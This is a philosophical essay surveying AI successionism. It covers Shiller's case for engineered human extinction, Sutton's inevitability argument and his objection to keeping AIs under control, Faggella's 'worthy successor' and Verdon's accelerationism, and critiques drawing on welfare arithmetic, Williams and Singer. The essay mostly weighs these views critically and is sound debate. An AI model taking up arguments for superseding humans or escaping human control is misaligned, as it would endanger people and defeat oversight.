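People who define humanity by lineage can accept all this and still exclude AI, because their test is descent rather than similarity to us. Latin turned into Italian over many centuries, and parents and children always spoke the same language, though an ancient Roman would not understand modern Italian. Esperanto also took much of its vocabulary from Latin and its descendants, but a man designed it in the nineteenth century, so we don't say that Latin turned into it. On this view, our distant descendants would continue humanity as Italian continued Latin, while an AI trained on human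 text would be like Esperanto, even if we found the AI easier to understand than our descendants.

Lineage alone, however, is not enough for humanity to continue. An unbroken line of parents and children connects us to the small lemur-like animals we evolved from, but we don't say that their kind has continued in us. Sauchelli's H requires traits as well as ancestry, so descendants who had lost language, tools and culture would not have it. A defender of lineage who accepts that condition must also accept that humanity could end without any disaster and without any generation noticing.

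Non-living things may also have a lineage. If AIs joined families and workplaces over several centuries, and each generation of AIs learned from the humans and AIs before it, the process would be more like Italian's gradual development from Latin than the invention of Esperanto. The argument from lineage is therefore strongest against a quick replacement, in which machines take over within a decade or two.

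Another response to the argument is to reject its second step. If far descendants are as strange as AIs, we could conclude that neither would be us. Hendrycks leans towards this view. He thinks we have strong reasons to care for our children's and grandchildren's world, but he does not think we must sacrifice people alive today for "moral strangers" in the deep future.

### Continuity as a matter of degree

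Eigenism replaces the question of whether something is us with the question of how much of us it carries. Hendrycks treats a person, an AI or a whole community as a pattern of information, made up of such things as memories, values, relationships and habits. A rational agent, in his view, should care about every being's wellbeing in proportion to its connectedness, meaning how much of the agent's own pattern it carries. The agent judges an outcome by multiplying each being's connectedness, c, by its wellbeing, w, and adding up the results:

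S = sum of (c × w)

An egoist gives themselves a connectedness (c) of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everyone the same c. Hendrycks wants something in between, and he calculates it with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a shared result among its contributors. If the pieces of a pattern are independent, each being that carries a piece gets credit equal to the piece's size divided by the number of beings that carry it. A being's connectedness is its total credit divided by the size of the whole pattern.

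Suppose Anna's pattern has size 100. Her memory of one childhood holiday has size 5, and only she and her sister share it. Each gets a credit of 2.5, so the holiday adds 0.025 to the sister's connectedness to Anna. Anna's knowledge of English has size 20, but more than a billion people share it, so it barely connects her to any one of them. Hendrycks estimates, for illustration, that a typical person carries about 58 per cent of their own pattern, their spouse 9 per cent and their best friend 2 per cent. An AI companion with years of private history would carry 7 per cent, if it is sentient. A foreign stranger carries less than a billionth of 1 per cent. He calls the inputs informed guesses.

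This discount for what everybody shares matters a great deal for an AI trained on human text. It has learned our languages, science and stories, but so have many people and every similar model. Hendrycks calls this "generic pretraining knowledge" and gives it little credit. He argues by the same reasoning that a vast number of new AIs could not outweigh the existing community by numbers alone, because they would only divide the credit for their common knowledge into smaller shares.

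An example shows how far this protects us. Suppose that the sort of knowledge found in books makes up 20 per cent of humanity's pattern, and that the AIs carry all of it and nothing else. Eight billion humans each have a wellbeing of 10. The score is then 10 if there are only humans. It changes as follows if 72 billion AIs join them or take their place:

| World | Humans' total connectedness | AIs' total connectedness | Score if each AI's wellbeing is 1 | If it is 20 | If it is 60 |
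|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Humans and AIs | 0.82 | 0.18 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 19 |
| AIs only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 12 |

Hendrycks is right that barely happy AIs make things worse for the community even if it survives. But the formula does not prevent replacement, although he heads one passage "Shapley prevents replacement". In this example, replacing humanity counts as an improvement if each AI's wellbeing is more than five times a human's. Making the AIs happier would help, but adding more of them would not, because their total connectedness stays at 0.2. If they carried only 1 per cent of our pattern, they would have to be a hundred times as happy as we are, and some enthusiasts expect them to be.

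If humans and AIs can live together without making each other worse off, the formula gives a higher score to keeping both than to keeping only the AIs, unless each AI's wellbeing is above 410. Hendrycks also wants AIs to enter society gradually and form lasting ties with particular people, and he would not give them much autonomy until they had. Joining society this way would raise their connectedness by giving them pieces of the pattern that they could not have got from books. He contrasts it with flooding the world with interchangeable AIs, which he calls "pattern terraforming".

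It is less clear that connectedness measures the right thing. Much of what people mean by humanity is what nearly everyone shares, such as language, grief, laughter and love of children. Hendrycks's measure weights these by how much information they contain, and the private details of eight billion lives probably contain far more. Most of those details will disappear within about a century anyway, as the people who remember them die. So the measure might show an enormous loss over a century in which nothing unusual had happened to humanity. Hendrycks allows that there may be better measures of connectedness, and one for humanity as a whole would need to give more weight to what each generation passes on.

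## The argument that replacement would be progress

A successionist can concede that AIs would not continue humanity and still argue that the world would be better with AIs in our place. The philosopher Derek Shiller has worked out this argument most carefully. Richard Sutton, Daniel Faggella and the physicist Guillaume Verdon have brought versions of it to a much larger audience. In the *Wall Street Journal*, David A. Price called technology figures who think this way "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The "secretly" in that title does not fit Shiller, Sutton, Faggella or Verdon, who have all argued in public.

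### Shiller on better lives

Shiller published *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. He assumes that engineers will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways they choose, so that these minds can fall in love, enjoy mathematics and write novels full of self-doubt. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out the faults that make human lives worse than they could be. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy. People therefore age, want things they cannot have, act against their own interests and are often cruel. Designers of artificial minds would have no reason to copy these faults.

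Shiller bases his moral premise on a judgement that most people share, that it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for a modest economic gain if this put a far greater burden on future generations. But a better climate policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people in the hotter world would never have existed under it. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly complain that we made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and many think that heating the planet would still be wrong. Shiller agrees. His Future Nonmaleficence Principle is that we should not benefit ourselves by putting a far greater burden on future generations, even if our choice affects who they will be.

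Shiller argues that anyone who accepts a duty not to harm future generations should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. Many people would disagree, because they think that harming someone is worse than failing to help. But when our choice determines who will exist, there is no particular person to harm or help. We are choosing between different groups of people with different levels of well-being, so a duty not to choose the lower level looks the same as a duty to choose the higher one. Shiller adds that almost any large policy will do some harm in the far future, so if harms counted and benefits did not, we could hardly do anything.

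Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and Shiller argues that they would support better lives if we used them for artificial creatures. He concludes that once such creatures can live significantly better lives than we do, and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race".

He does not want anyone to die for this. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He rules out force and does not want to bar anyone from having children. He leaves open whether we are strictly obliged to replace ourselves, and claims only that doing so would be the "good and decent thing". In a footnote, he says he finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all other animals, since life in the wild involves so much suffering.

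Most people would rather improve human beings than replace them, and this is also the natural response for a transhumanist. Shiller answers that nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, so building a good life from scratch will probably be easier than fixing an existing one. Shiller adds that even perfected humans would need farmland and houses. These are forecasts, and it is unclear whether artificial successors would need fewer resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single advanced AI chip can draw around a thousand, but one chip can serve many users, and a person needs much more than a powered brain.

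Others object that a life without faults would be shallow. He agrees that obstacles can make a life better, but he thinks it very unlikely that evolution happened to give us the best mix of obstacles. Nobody teaches their children to waste money so that they will appreciate being solvent. If artificial creatures needed setbacks, their designers could supply them, such as gambling problems or a tendency to fail in love.

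Shiller accepts that opponents may treat the argument as a reductio, rejecting one of its assumptions because they find the conclusion unacceptable. He suggests three they might reject: that we can build artificial minds and know that we have done so, that something can replace what is valuable in us, and that we owe much to future generations.

### Sutton on inevitability

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

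1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". If it passes to augmented humans, there might be no AI successor. The argument therefore supports the claim that unaltered humans will lose control, but it does not show who or what will take it, or whether unaltered humans will die out.

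Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming the change. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, and parents can make an intelligent child without knowing anything about intelligence. He thinks the makers of a designed mind would understand it, so they could change it in new ways and much faster, and it could design further minds in turn. In *The future of AI*, a talk in February 2026, he called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He thinks people should meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", though he expected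 superintelligent agents to take several decades.

Today's AI does not fit this account very well. Engineers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but they do not design most of what it learns, and they only partly understand it. In this respect they are more like parents than Sutton's contrast between replication and design allows. If design is an advance on replication because designers understand what they make, then building an AI that nobody fully understands is not yet that advance.

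Sutton's attitude also comes from a low opinion of the present. He told Patel that he thinks the world is "pretty bad" and that most people have little influence over it, whoever controls the governments and the bombs. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s could reasonably have wanted change and still have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. He added that we would worry about handing power to future Nazis, even though they would be human. Sutton accepted that we should try to make the future good, and said that change should be voluntary, not imposed on others.

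He also has a moral objection to keeping AIs under control. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that in some contexts we might think of them more as citizens than as tools. He excludes systems such as self-driving cars. If the AIs have interests, this is a serious argument for giving them rights, but the rights of citizens do not normally include a right to replace other citizens.

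### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella, who runs the market research company Emerj (TechTarget, *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*), starts from a different kind of value. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly prefer it to determine the future of life in our place. In the show notes to his interview *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes such minds as ones that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

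They deserve it mainly because of what Faggella calls potentia. He takes the word from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza and uses it for all the powers that help a living thing to persist. A sea snail has a shell and a few reflexes. Humans also have memory, language, science and friendship. Faggella thinks that these powers opened up kinds of value that a snail could not imagine, and that later minds will have powers and values that we cannot imagine. He compares life to a flame and each species to a torch that carries it for a time, and he thinks we should care more about the flame. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, reads potentia as "the spark of life", which catches the tone but leaves out that Faggella defines it as a set of powers.

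Shapiro, who used to believe in succession, finds a more sober version of the argument in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark sorts living things by how much of themselves they can change. Trees and insects are Life 1.0, because their genes fix nearly everything about them. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can learn but cannot change their bodies much. Machines that could rewrite their programs and rebuild their hardware would be Life 3.0. Shapiro thinks this classification cannot be faulted as a description, but he rejects the conclusion that we have a duty to step aside. One can agree with him, because a being that can change everything about itself can also change for the worse.

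*Wired* reported that about a hundred people attended Faggella's symposium, and that he wanted a successor to be conscious and able to keep developing and creating new forms of experience. He also said that the group was not campaigning for the destruction of humanity and, if anything, wanted AI to slow down until people knew they were going in the right direction. Someone who holds out for a worthy successor has a reason to oppose nearly every AI that a company might build in a hurry. But Faggella also thinks that humans cannot stay in charge for ever, so he expects to delay the handover rather than avoid it.

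### Verdon and thermodynamics

Verdon launched the effective accelerationism movement in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. He worked on quantum computing before starting a company that designs AI chips. In the movement's founding notes, he and a pseudonymous co-author wrote that they wanted to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a tendency in physics towards larger and cleverer civilisations that capture more energy. They added that they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life.

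The physics behind this is real. In the late 1990s Gavin Crooks derived a formula for small systems in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. It compares the chance that a system will follow a certain path with the chance that it will follow the same path backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the system gives off during the process, T is the temperature, and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A process that gives off heat equal to 10 times kT is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse. The physicist Jeremy England built on this kind of result to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy will often settle into structures that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. He thought this might help explain how life began. Verdon extends the idea to civilisations and AI.

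The formula contains no term for intelligence or goodness. A burning log gives off thousands of times as much heat per kilogram as a person does, but nobody thinks that replacing a village with a forest fire would be progress. If the universe does tend to turn useful energy into heat, it will do so without our help. That tendency is no reason to prefer machines to people unless the machines do something worthwhile with the energy.

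### The argument in general form

| | What would make successors better | Why humans would give way |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Happier, kinder and healthier lives | They use resources that could support better lives |
| Sutton | Minds that can understand and redesign themselves | More intelligent beings gain power over time |
| Faggella | More potentia, together with consciousness | No species can stay in charge for ever |
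| Verdon | A greater ability to capture and use energy | Intelligence has to leave biology behind to keep growing |

Despite these differences, one argument covers most of the ground:

1. AIs could have better lives than humans, or could achieve higher goods.
2. Value counts the same wherever it occurs, in a brain or in a computer.
3. We should bring about the better outcome if the cost to us is bearable.
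4. Humans stand in the way of that outcome, or AIs will overtake them anyway.
5. So we should let AIs take humanity's place, and this would be progress.

Someone who thinks it is permissible to give special weight to one's own kind will dispute the inference from premises 2 and 3 to the conclusion, even if the machines turn out to be everything Shiller hopes. The other objections do not depend on this view.

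### Better by what measure?

Critics of successionism sometimes use a parable to attack premise 1. A woman enjoys walking in a forest. A man offers to replace it with one that has more of whatever she likes, including plastic plants that are greener than the real ones and drones that sing more than the birds do. She says she likes real plants. When he asks what exactly she likes about them, she mentions how they grow and smell, the insects that live in them and the sound of the leaves. He offers an artificial version of each that would score higher. She will never be able to list everything she likes, so the new forest will lack whatever she forgets to mention.

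The same thing could happen to love or happiness if a powerful AI increased some measure of them as far as possible. Scientific measures have the same problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A page of random letters scores higher than a page of *Hamlet*, because English has patterns that allow a shorter program and random letters have none. Entropy is highest when everything has spread out into a thin gas, while its opposite, negentropy, is highest in a universe frozen into perfect order. Anyone who equates value with complexity or order would have to welcome one of these worlds.

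Potentia is less vulnerable than these, because it covers many different powers and Faggella also insists on consciousness. But its link with persistence is a problem. Love and curiosity may have helped our ancestors survive, but a mind that wanted only to persist would keep them only while they helped it survive. It might last longer by spending all its resources on armour and spare parts. Moravec expected uploaded minds to discard their memories and interests to keep up with competitors. If Faggella would think less of a successor that did so, he values something besides the power to persist.

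Defenders of replacement have a good answer to the parable. Plastic plants are an obviously bad idea, but a better forest might have trees the size of coastal redwoods, with gardens growing in the soil that collects on their branches 200 feet up. It might have fruit, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack anyone. Most people would be delighted if such a forest existed somewhere. Present forests are also not pristine. Loggers have cut down about 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, and a fungus has almost wiped out the American chestnut. Someone who refuses to improve a forest without a complete theory of what makes forests good could not restore the redwoods or chestnuts either.

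In the same way, someone fifty years from now might know an AI well, find it wiser and more compassionate than themselves, and prefer it to a child as their successor. They would be using ordinary judgement rather than maximising a formula, so successionism need not depend on a single measure of value. But this also limits what successionists can claim, because we recognise the better forest by knowing what we like about forests, while Faggella's higher goods are supposed to lie beyond anything we can imagine. People who want the new forest in one place also usually want to keep the old ones elsewhere, and humans, unlike trees, have opinions about whether they should be replaced.

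Perhaps we should distrust our present judgement. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing control to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy. It argues that fixing the world around something close to today's values would probably miss almost all possible value. History gives this some support. If people in 1700 had been able to fix their values for ever, they might have made slavery permanent. But humans gave up defending slavery through their own arguments and struggles. The example supports leaving our values open to change, but it supports a handover only if the AIs would be better than we are at telling moral insight from moral error.

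### Successors who feel nothing

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a society that produces economic and technological wonders but contains nobody whose welfare matters, which he called a "Disneyland without children". He suggested it could arise if digital minds competing for work handed over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that were faster or cheaper. If those programs were not conscious, the conscious minds that used them would gradually lose their place in the economy, and consciousness could disappear from the world without anyone deciding to remove it.

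The successionist can require that any successor have experience, as Faggella does. Shiller builds this condition into his assumptions. He also rightly warns against relying on doubts about consciousness alone, because they "leave the moral question untouched". If science later removed the doubts, someone who had no other objection would have to accept replacement. But the condition would be hard to maintain in practice, because competition would not select for experience. A world that handed control to conscious AIs might still end up as Bostrom's empty Disneyland a century later.

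A more radical reply is that consciousness matters less than people think. *On the moral patiency of non-sentient beings (part 1)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the view that agency and values are more fundamental, since a being could have goals and make choices without feeling anything. Part of its case is practical. If two civilisations could help or destroy each other, it would be foolish for one to refuse all dealings because the other had no feelings. That is a good reason to keep agreements with machines, as companies do with each other, but it doesn't make a universe containing only unfeeling machines good, any more than one containing only companies.

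### Ten humans or a thousand machines

Premise 3 depends on what makes one outcome better than another. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 humans, each with a welfare of 8 (a very good life), or 1,000 digital minds, each with a welfare of 1 (a life barely worth living). Total welfare would be 80 for the humans and 1,000 for the digital minds.

We may be unsure whether the machines are conscious. If they are not, their total is zero. If p is the probability that they are, their expected total is 1,000 × p, which exceeds 80 when p is above 8 per cent. Many people who think machine consciousness unlikely would still put p above 8 per cent, as would most respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey. On this calculation, they should all favour replacement.

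The total view doesn't naturally support keeping a small human reserve. Keeping one human would mean giving up 100 of the machines, so someone adding up welfare could justify it only by counting each unit of human welfare more than 12 times as much as a unit of machine welfare.

The result changes completely with another view of what makes outcomes better. The table adds a third possibility, closer to Shiller's own proposal, in which the same resources support 100 digital minds that each live better than a human:

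| View | 10 humans at 8 | 1,000 digital minds at 1 | 100 digital minds at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 80 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average welfare | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Welfare of the people already alive, if replacement means their deaths | 80 | 0 | 0 |

On the average view, a world is better if the beings in it are better off on average. Replacing the humans with the thousand machines would then be a disaster, even if we were certain the machines were conscious, because their average could never rise above 1. But the average view favours replacing the humans with the hundred machines at 12 if p is above 67 per cent and we score a world without any minds as zero. It therefore counts against crowding the world with mediocre lives, but not against replacement as such.

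The last row comes from a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. In its usual form, the view holds that creating someone does not benefit them, because they would not otherwise have existed to miss anything. The machines' welfare, however great, therefore does not count when we decide whether to make them. If making room for them meant killing the ten humans, the result would be a loss of 80 with no gain to offset it.

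However, the ten humans might live out their lives in comfort and have no children. Nobody alive would then be worse off, apart from any distress at the prospect, and the children they might have had would never exist to be worse off. The person-affecting view gives no reason either to replace humanity in this way or to refuse.

All three views have uncomfortable implications elsewhere. Derek Parfit showed that the total view implies that a vast enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of wonderful lives, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. The thousand machines at 1 are a small example. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, including Michael Huemer, whom Shiller cites. The average view implies that adding someone in torment improves a world where everyone else is in worse torment. The person-affecting view makes it hard to explain what is wrong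 with ruining the climate for people who would not otherwise have existed, which is why Shiller regards its denial of any serious duty to the future as extreme. The arithmetic therefore gives a clear answer only to people who have already decided which view is right, and that is one of the hardest questions in ethics.

Even on the total view, the threshold of 8 per cent is too low, because it holds only if conscious machines would have lives worth living. If there is a chance q that they would have a welfare of −1 instead of 1, their expected total falls to 1,000 × p × (1 − 2q). Someone who thinks it 20 per cent likely that the machines are conscious should then refuse if q is above 30 per cent.

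The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that the resources will last for ten generations, and that researchers could find out for certain within one generation whether the machines are conscious. If people replace themselves at once, the expected total is 10,000 × p. If they wait for one generation, they get 80 from that generation, then 9,000 from the machines if these are conscious, or 720 from nine more generations of humans if they are not. The expected total from waiting is 800 + 8,280 × p, so immediate replacement is better only if p is above about 47 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, the expected totals are 1,000 for immediate replacement and 1,628 for waiting. Researchers might not find the answer within a generation. But people who wait can still choose replacement later, whereas extinction is permanent, so even someone who cares only about total welfare has a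 strong reason to go slowly.

### Killing, displacing and creating

Adding up welfare also makes it seem that creating new lives can make up for killing. A surgeon who lets a patient die cannot excuse it by having two happy children. Most people think the patient had a claim on the surgeon, whereas the children had no claim to exist. On this view, killing eight billion people would be a terrible wrong, however many happy machines replaced them.

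Shiller's proposal avoids this objection because it involves no killing, but it probably would not lead to the extinction he wants, since he would not force anyone to stop having children. Suppose that 99 per cent of people choose to have none, while the remaining 80 million and their descendants have three children per couple. Each generation is then 50 per cent larger than the last, and after about 12 generations there are eight billion people again. A voluntary movement could shrink humanity for a time, but extinction would require practically everyone to take part, or somebody to force those who refused.

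Displacement can also seriously harm people without killing them. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little. Shiller thinks the last humans need not despair, but some surely would. Many people care what happens to their families, languages and unfinished work after they die, and they would regard the end of humanity as one of the worst things that could happen to them.

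In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher suggests how machines might reduce this loss. He argues that our lives may have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, which he calls a collective afterlife, and that artificial offspring could help provide one. A person who found this comforting might mind extinction less. But Danaher argues for creating artificial offspring because they would add something to human lives. That gives us no reason to have fewer humans, and his argument is stronger if humans and artificial offspring exist together.

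The case for creating the machines at all is also open to dispute. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) restates an argument from Nicholas Agar's 2010 book against radical enhancement, that we have no obligation to create beings who will replace, absorb or govern us. Hughes, a transhumanist who spent fifteen years disagreeing with Agar, still thinks the argument is weak against gradual, democratic enhancement, but strong against building completely alien machine minds. A total utilitarian would reply that we are obliged to create those minds if they would have enough welfare. Hughes and the utilitarian could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether we can be obliged to create beings because they would be happy.

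### If AIs will overtake us anyway

Premise 4 contains two claims. The first is that humans use resources that AIs could use better. If so, humans' departure would improve the outcome, and the argument needs someone to act. The second is that AIs will overtake humans anyway, in which case nobody needs to do anything, and it is hard to see how the outcome could be anyone's duty.

A trend in nature does not create a duty to help it along, as Rubin argued about evolution. The same applies to Verdon's argument from physics and Sutton's stages of the universe. Life came after planets, but coming later did not make it better. If living things are better than bare rock, that is because some of them have lives that are good for them, and we would have to show the same about designed minds.

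Sutton's prediction is also less certain than he suggests. Governments have restrained some technologies without a world government and without agreeing on much else. They phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them. AI is harder to restrain, because it promises far more profit and may need no rare materials once the chips exist. But these cases show that a technology is not unstoppable just because no one speaks for all of humanity, which is the first step in Sutton's argument.

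The fourth step also needs more support. Among humans, the cleverest people rarely hold the most power, because power depends on money, allies, laws and the wish to have it. Sutton could answer that the gap between us and a superintelligence would be more like the gap between chimpanzees and us, and chimpanzees have no laws that bind humans. This reasonable fear is a strong reason to decide what such a machine will want before anyone builds it, and it counts against welcoming the machine regardless of what it wants.

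Patel drew this conclusion in the interview. He accepted that succession was coming but compared it to raising children. Good parents do not decide their son's career, but they try to make him honest in case he becomes president. Sutton doubted that people share any universal values, and thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one's own way. But building a superintelligence also pushes the future in a particular direction for everyone, including people who wanted something else.

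Many people at AI companies now treat the handover as a fact. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an AI developer at one of the large laboratories who expects an AI to rule humanity permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. He would prefer a different outcome, but he says that "we cannot stop at this point", and he fears even more that everybody might die. He may well be right that no single engineer could prevent the handover. But when he and thousands of colleagues predict that the work will continue, they are partly predicting their own behaviour, and their forecast can come true because they have stopped considering anything else.

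In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that such views spread, whatever their merits, because they relieve distress. People who find it painful to watch AI advance because they believe it may be catastrophic can feel better by coming to see humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This gives us a reason to examine our motives if we find successionism attractive, but it cannot show that Shiller's premises are false. The same distress could just as easily lead other people to believe that AI will never matter much.

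## Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Larry Page was also questioning his opponents' motives when he called Elon Musk a speciesist. Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight merely because of its species, and people who use the word usually intend the comparison with racism. If the charge is fair, anyone who wants humans to remain when better digital minds could replace them is a kind of bigot. Faggella made a milder version of the charge at a symposium in New York, where he said it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is.

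### From animals to machines

*Science and Speciesism* recounts that Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s and that the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it. In *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, a Polish translation of the opening of his book *Animal Liberation Now*, Singer (2023) starts from the principle that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Treatment can still differ, because children need to learn to read, while pigs may need only food, space and the company of other pigs. But if a pig and a child feel similar pain, the pain counts equally. The principle covers every being that can suffer or enjoy anything. It leaves out stones, because nothing we do to a stone makes it better or worse off.

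People often answer that humans are rational, self-aware and capable of morality. Singer replies that a newborn baby is less rational and self-aware than many animals, yet nobody thinks we may therefore use babies as we use animals. He also cites experiments by Lucius Caviola and others in which people had to choose between helping a human and helping a chimpanzee. Even when told that the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 66 per cent chose the human. Singer concludes that intelligence is not the real reason people put humans first.

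The same reasoning can support AI successors:

1. Similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. Species is no more relevant to this than race.
3. Some digital minds will have interests as strong as ours, or stronger.
4. So it is bigotry to give their interests less weight because they are not human.
5. So it is bigotry to prefer a future of humans to a future of equal or better digital minds.

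The step from 4 to 5 is the weak one. Pigs on a factory farm already exist, and a farmer who ignores their pain wrongs them. The AIs that would fill a future without us do not exist yet, so deciding not to create them is more like deciding not to breed more dogs, which wrongs no dog. To reach 5, the successionist must also reject the person-affecting view, and many people who care a great deal about animals would not reject it.

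Singer comes close to accepting 5. In *Doing the Most Good*, Singer (2015) writes that the replacement of our species by other conscious, intelligent life is "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". But being impartial also means counting the interests of the people who would be replaced. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that an impartial utilitarian would have no inherent preference for a human future, and that extinction would still be terrible for everyone alive at the time. So a person can reject speciesism completely and still fight an AI that is trying to kill eight billion people.

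The balance of power may differ too. Singer argues that racism, sexism and speciesism all serve a dominant group that wants to exploit others. Humans dominate pigs and, for now, control most AIs, so his suspicion of preferring humans is reasonable in both cases. But humans facing a superintelligence would be weaker than it. People who would find the slogan "our own kind first" ugly from a powerful group often accept something like it from a small nation trying not to disappear.

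Defences of a preference for humans differ in strength. A weak one might show only that resisting replacement is wrong but excusable, as we might excuse a mother who lies to the police to protect her son. A stronger one might show that both resisting and giving way are permissible. The strongest might show that it would be wrong not to resist.

### Williams on whose side we are on

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of preferring humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that people who put humans first need only mean that humans are "more important to us", which he thought hardly surprising. He thought critics of speciesism misread this as a claim that humans are more important than other creatures from the point of view of the universe. Williams replied that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important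 or unimportant to it.

This is a good answer to some successionists. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports that Sutton, asked about human extinction, said that if we really were "holding the universe back" from being as good as it could be, "I think it would be OK". Williams would have said that we cannot hold the universe back, because it has no goal. Sutton's preference about the future is a human preference like any other.

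However, a successionist does not need to claim that anything matters to the universe. If conscious AIs existed, what happened to them would matter to them. Williams removes any higher authority that could rule against humans, but humans and AIs would each still be important to themselves.

Williams anticipated this difficulty. He observed that animals cannot ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A man who thought the only question about women was how men should treat them would already be prejudiced. Williams then imagined intelligent aliens who could argue back, who are kind and reasonable and run peaceful societies much more successfully than we do. They have found that peace requires them to be in charge, and they offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and as much of our culture as necessary. Some humans would collaborate, and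 others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity".

The collaborators might say that they follow principles any rational being could accept. Williams asked what they would do if the aliens, after careful study, concluded that things would never go well here until humans were gone. The collaborators, by their own standards, could not be sure that their reluctance to agree was more than another selfish prejudice. Williams thought that "Which side are you on?" could be the only question left for people who try to step entirely outside the human point of view.

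Singer answered a version of this question in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023). The economist Tyler Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would sign up to fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied that he would, if the aliens were wiser than us, knew how to make the world better for everyone and gave full weight to human interests. So Williams showed how much the collaborators would have to be willing to give up, which most people would refuse to do, but he did not show that the collaborators contradict themselves.

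On Williams's view, people may resist replacement, but it is less clear whether they must. He called loyalty to one's species an ethical idea that we already use, for instance when we hear that there are people in a burning building and send help without asking what they are like. Someone who feels that loyalty could call a person who collaborated in replacing humans a traitor. But Williams had no argument that someone who does not feel it is making a mistake. He also held that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with something they already care about. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against several complaints by the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that this theory of reasons is open to dispute. If the theory is false, we might have a reason to make way for better beings even if we did not want to.

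### Panickssery on preferring one's own

Nina Panickssery makes a more personal case in her 2025 blog post *Why I am not a successionist*. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a theory of value on which only biological humans counted. But she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to other people with similar qualities. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she objects to philosophies that do not allow for this preference.

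She does not want humans to stay the same forever. She would accept very gradual improvement, if each generation came from the one before and endorsed it. She compares this to our evolution from apes. She says it would have been quite different if the apes had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the apes and taken over the planet. She thinks she might even accept uploading her family, if the copies were accurate and their lives in the computer were equally real.

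People who commented on the post asked what "my kind" meant. It could refer to DNA, shared culture or simply an unbroken connection between generations. One commenter said that anyone willing to let their grandchildren replace them was already a successionist and was only disagreeing about which successors to accept. That conclusion is hasty, because grandchildren would not be pushing anyone aside. But the question about "kind" is fair. If a continuous connection between generations is enough, and uploads can have it, then the dividing line is not between humans and machines. Partiality to one's own also does not always favour one's own species. Someone could feel closer to an uploaded sister than to a human stranger, and on Hendrycks's proposed measure of connectedness, a sentient AI companion with years of shared history would rank far above a stranger abroad.

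Another commenter pointed out that people are also born with a desire to hurt those who oppose them, and that he works hard to overcome his. So a preference is not good just because it is innate. Someone replied that we can keep some inherited preferences without giving up our other goals, while other inherited preferences conflict with those goals. This reply helps Panickssery's case only if humans and AIs can both flourish. The first commenter answered that a world with no room for sentient AIs would sacrifice some of his other goals, such as more joy and variety.

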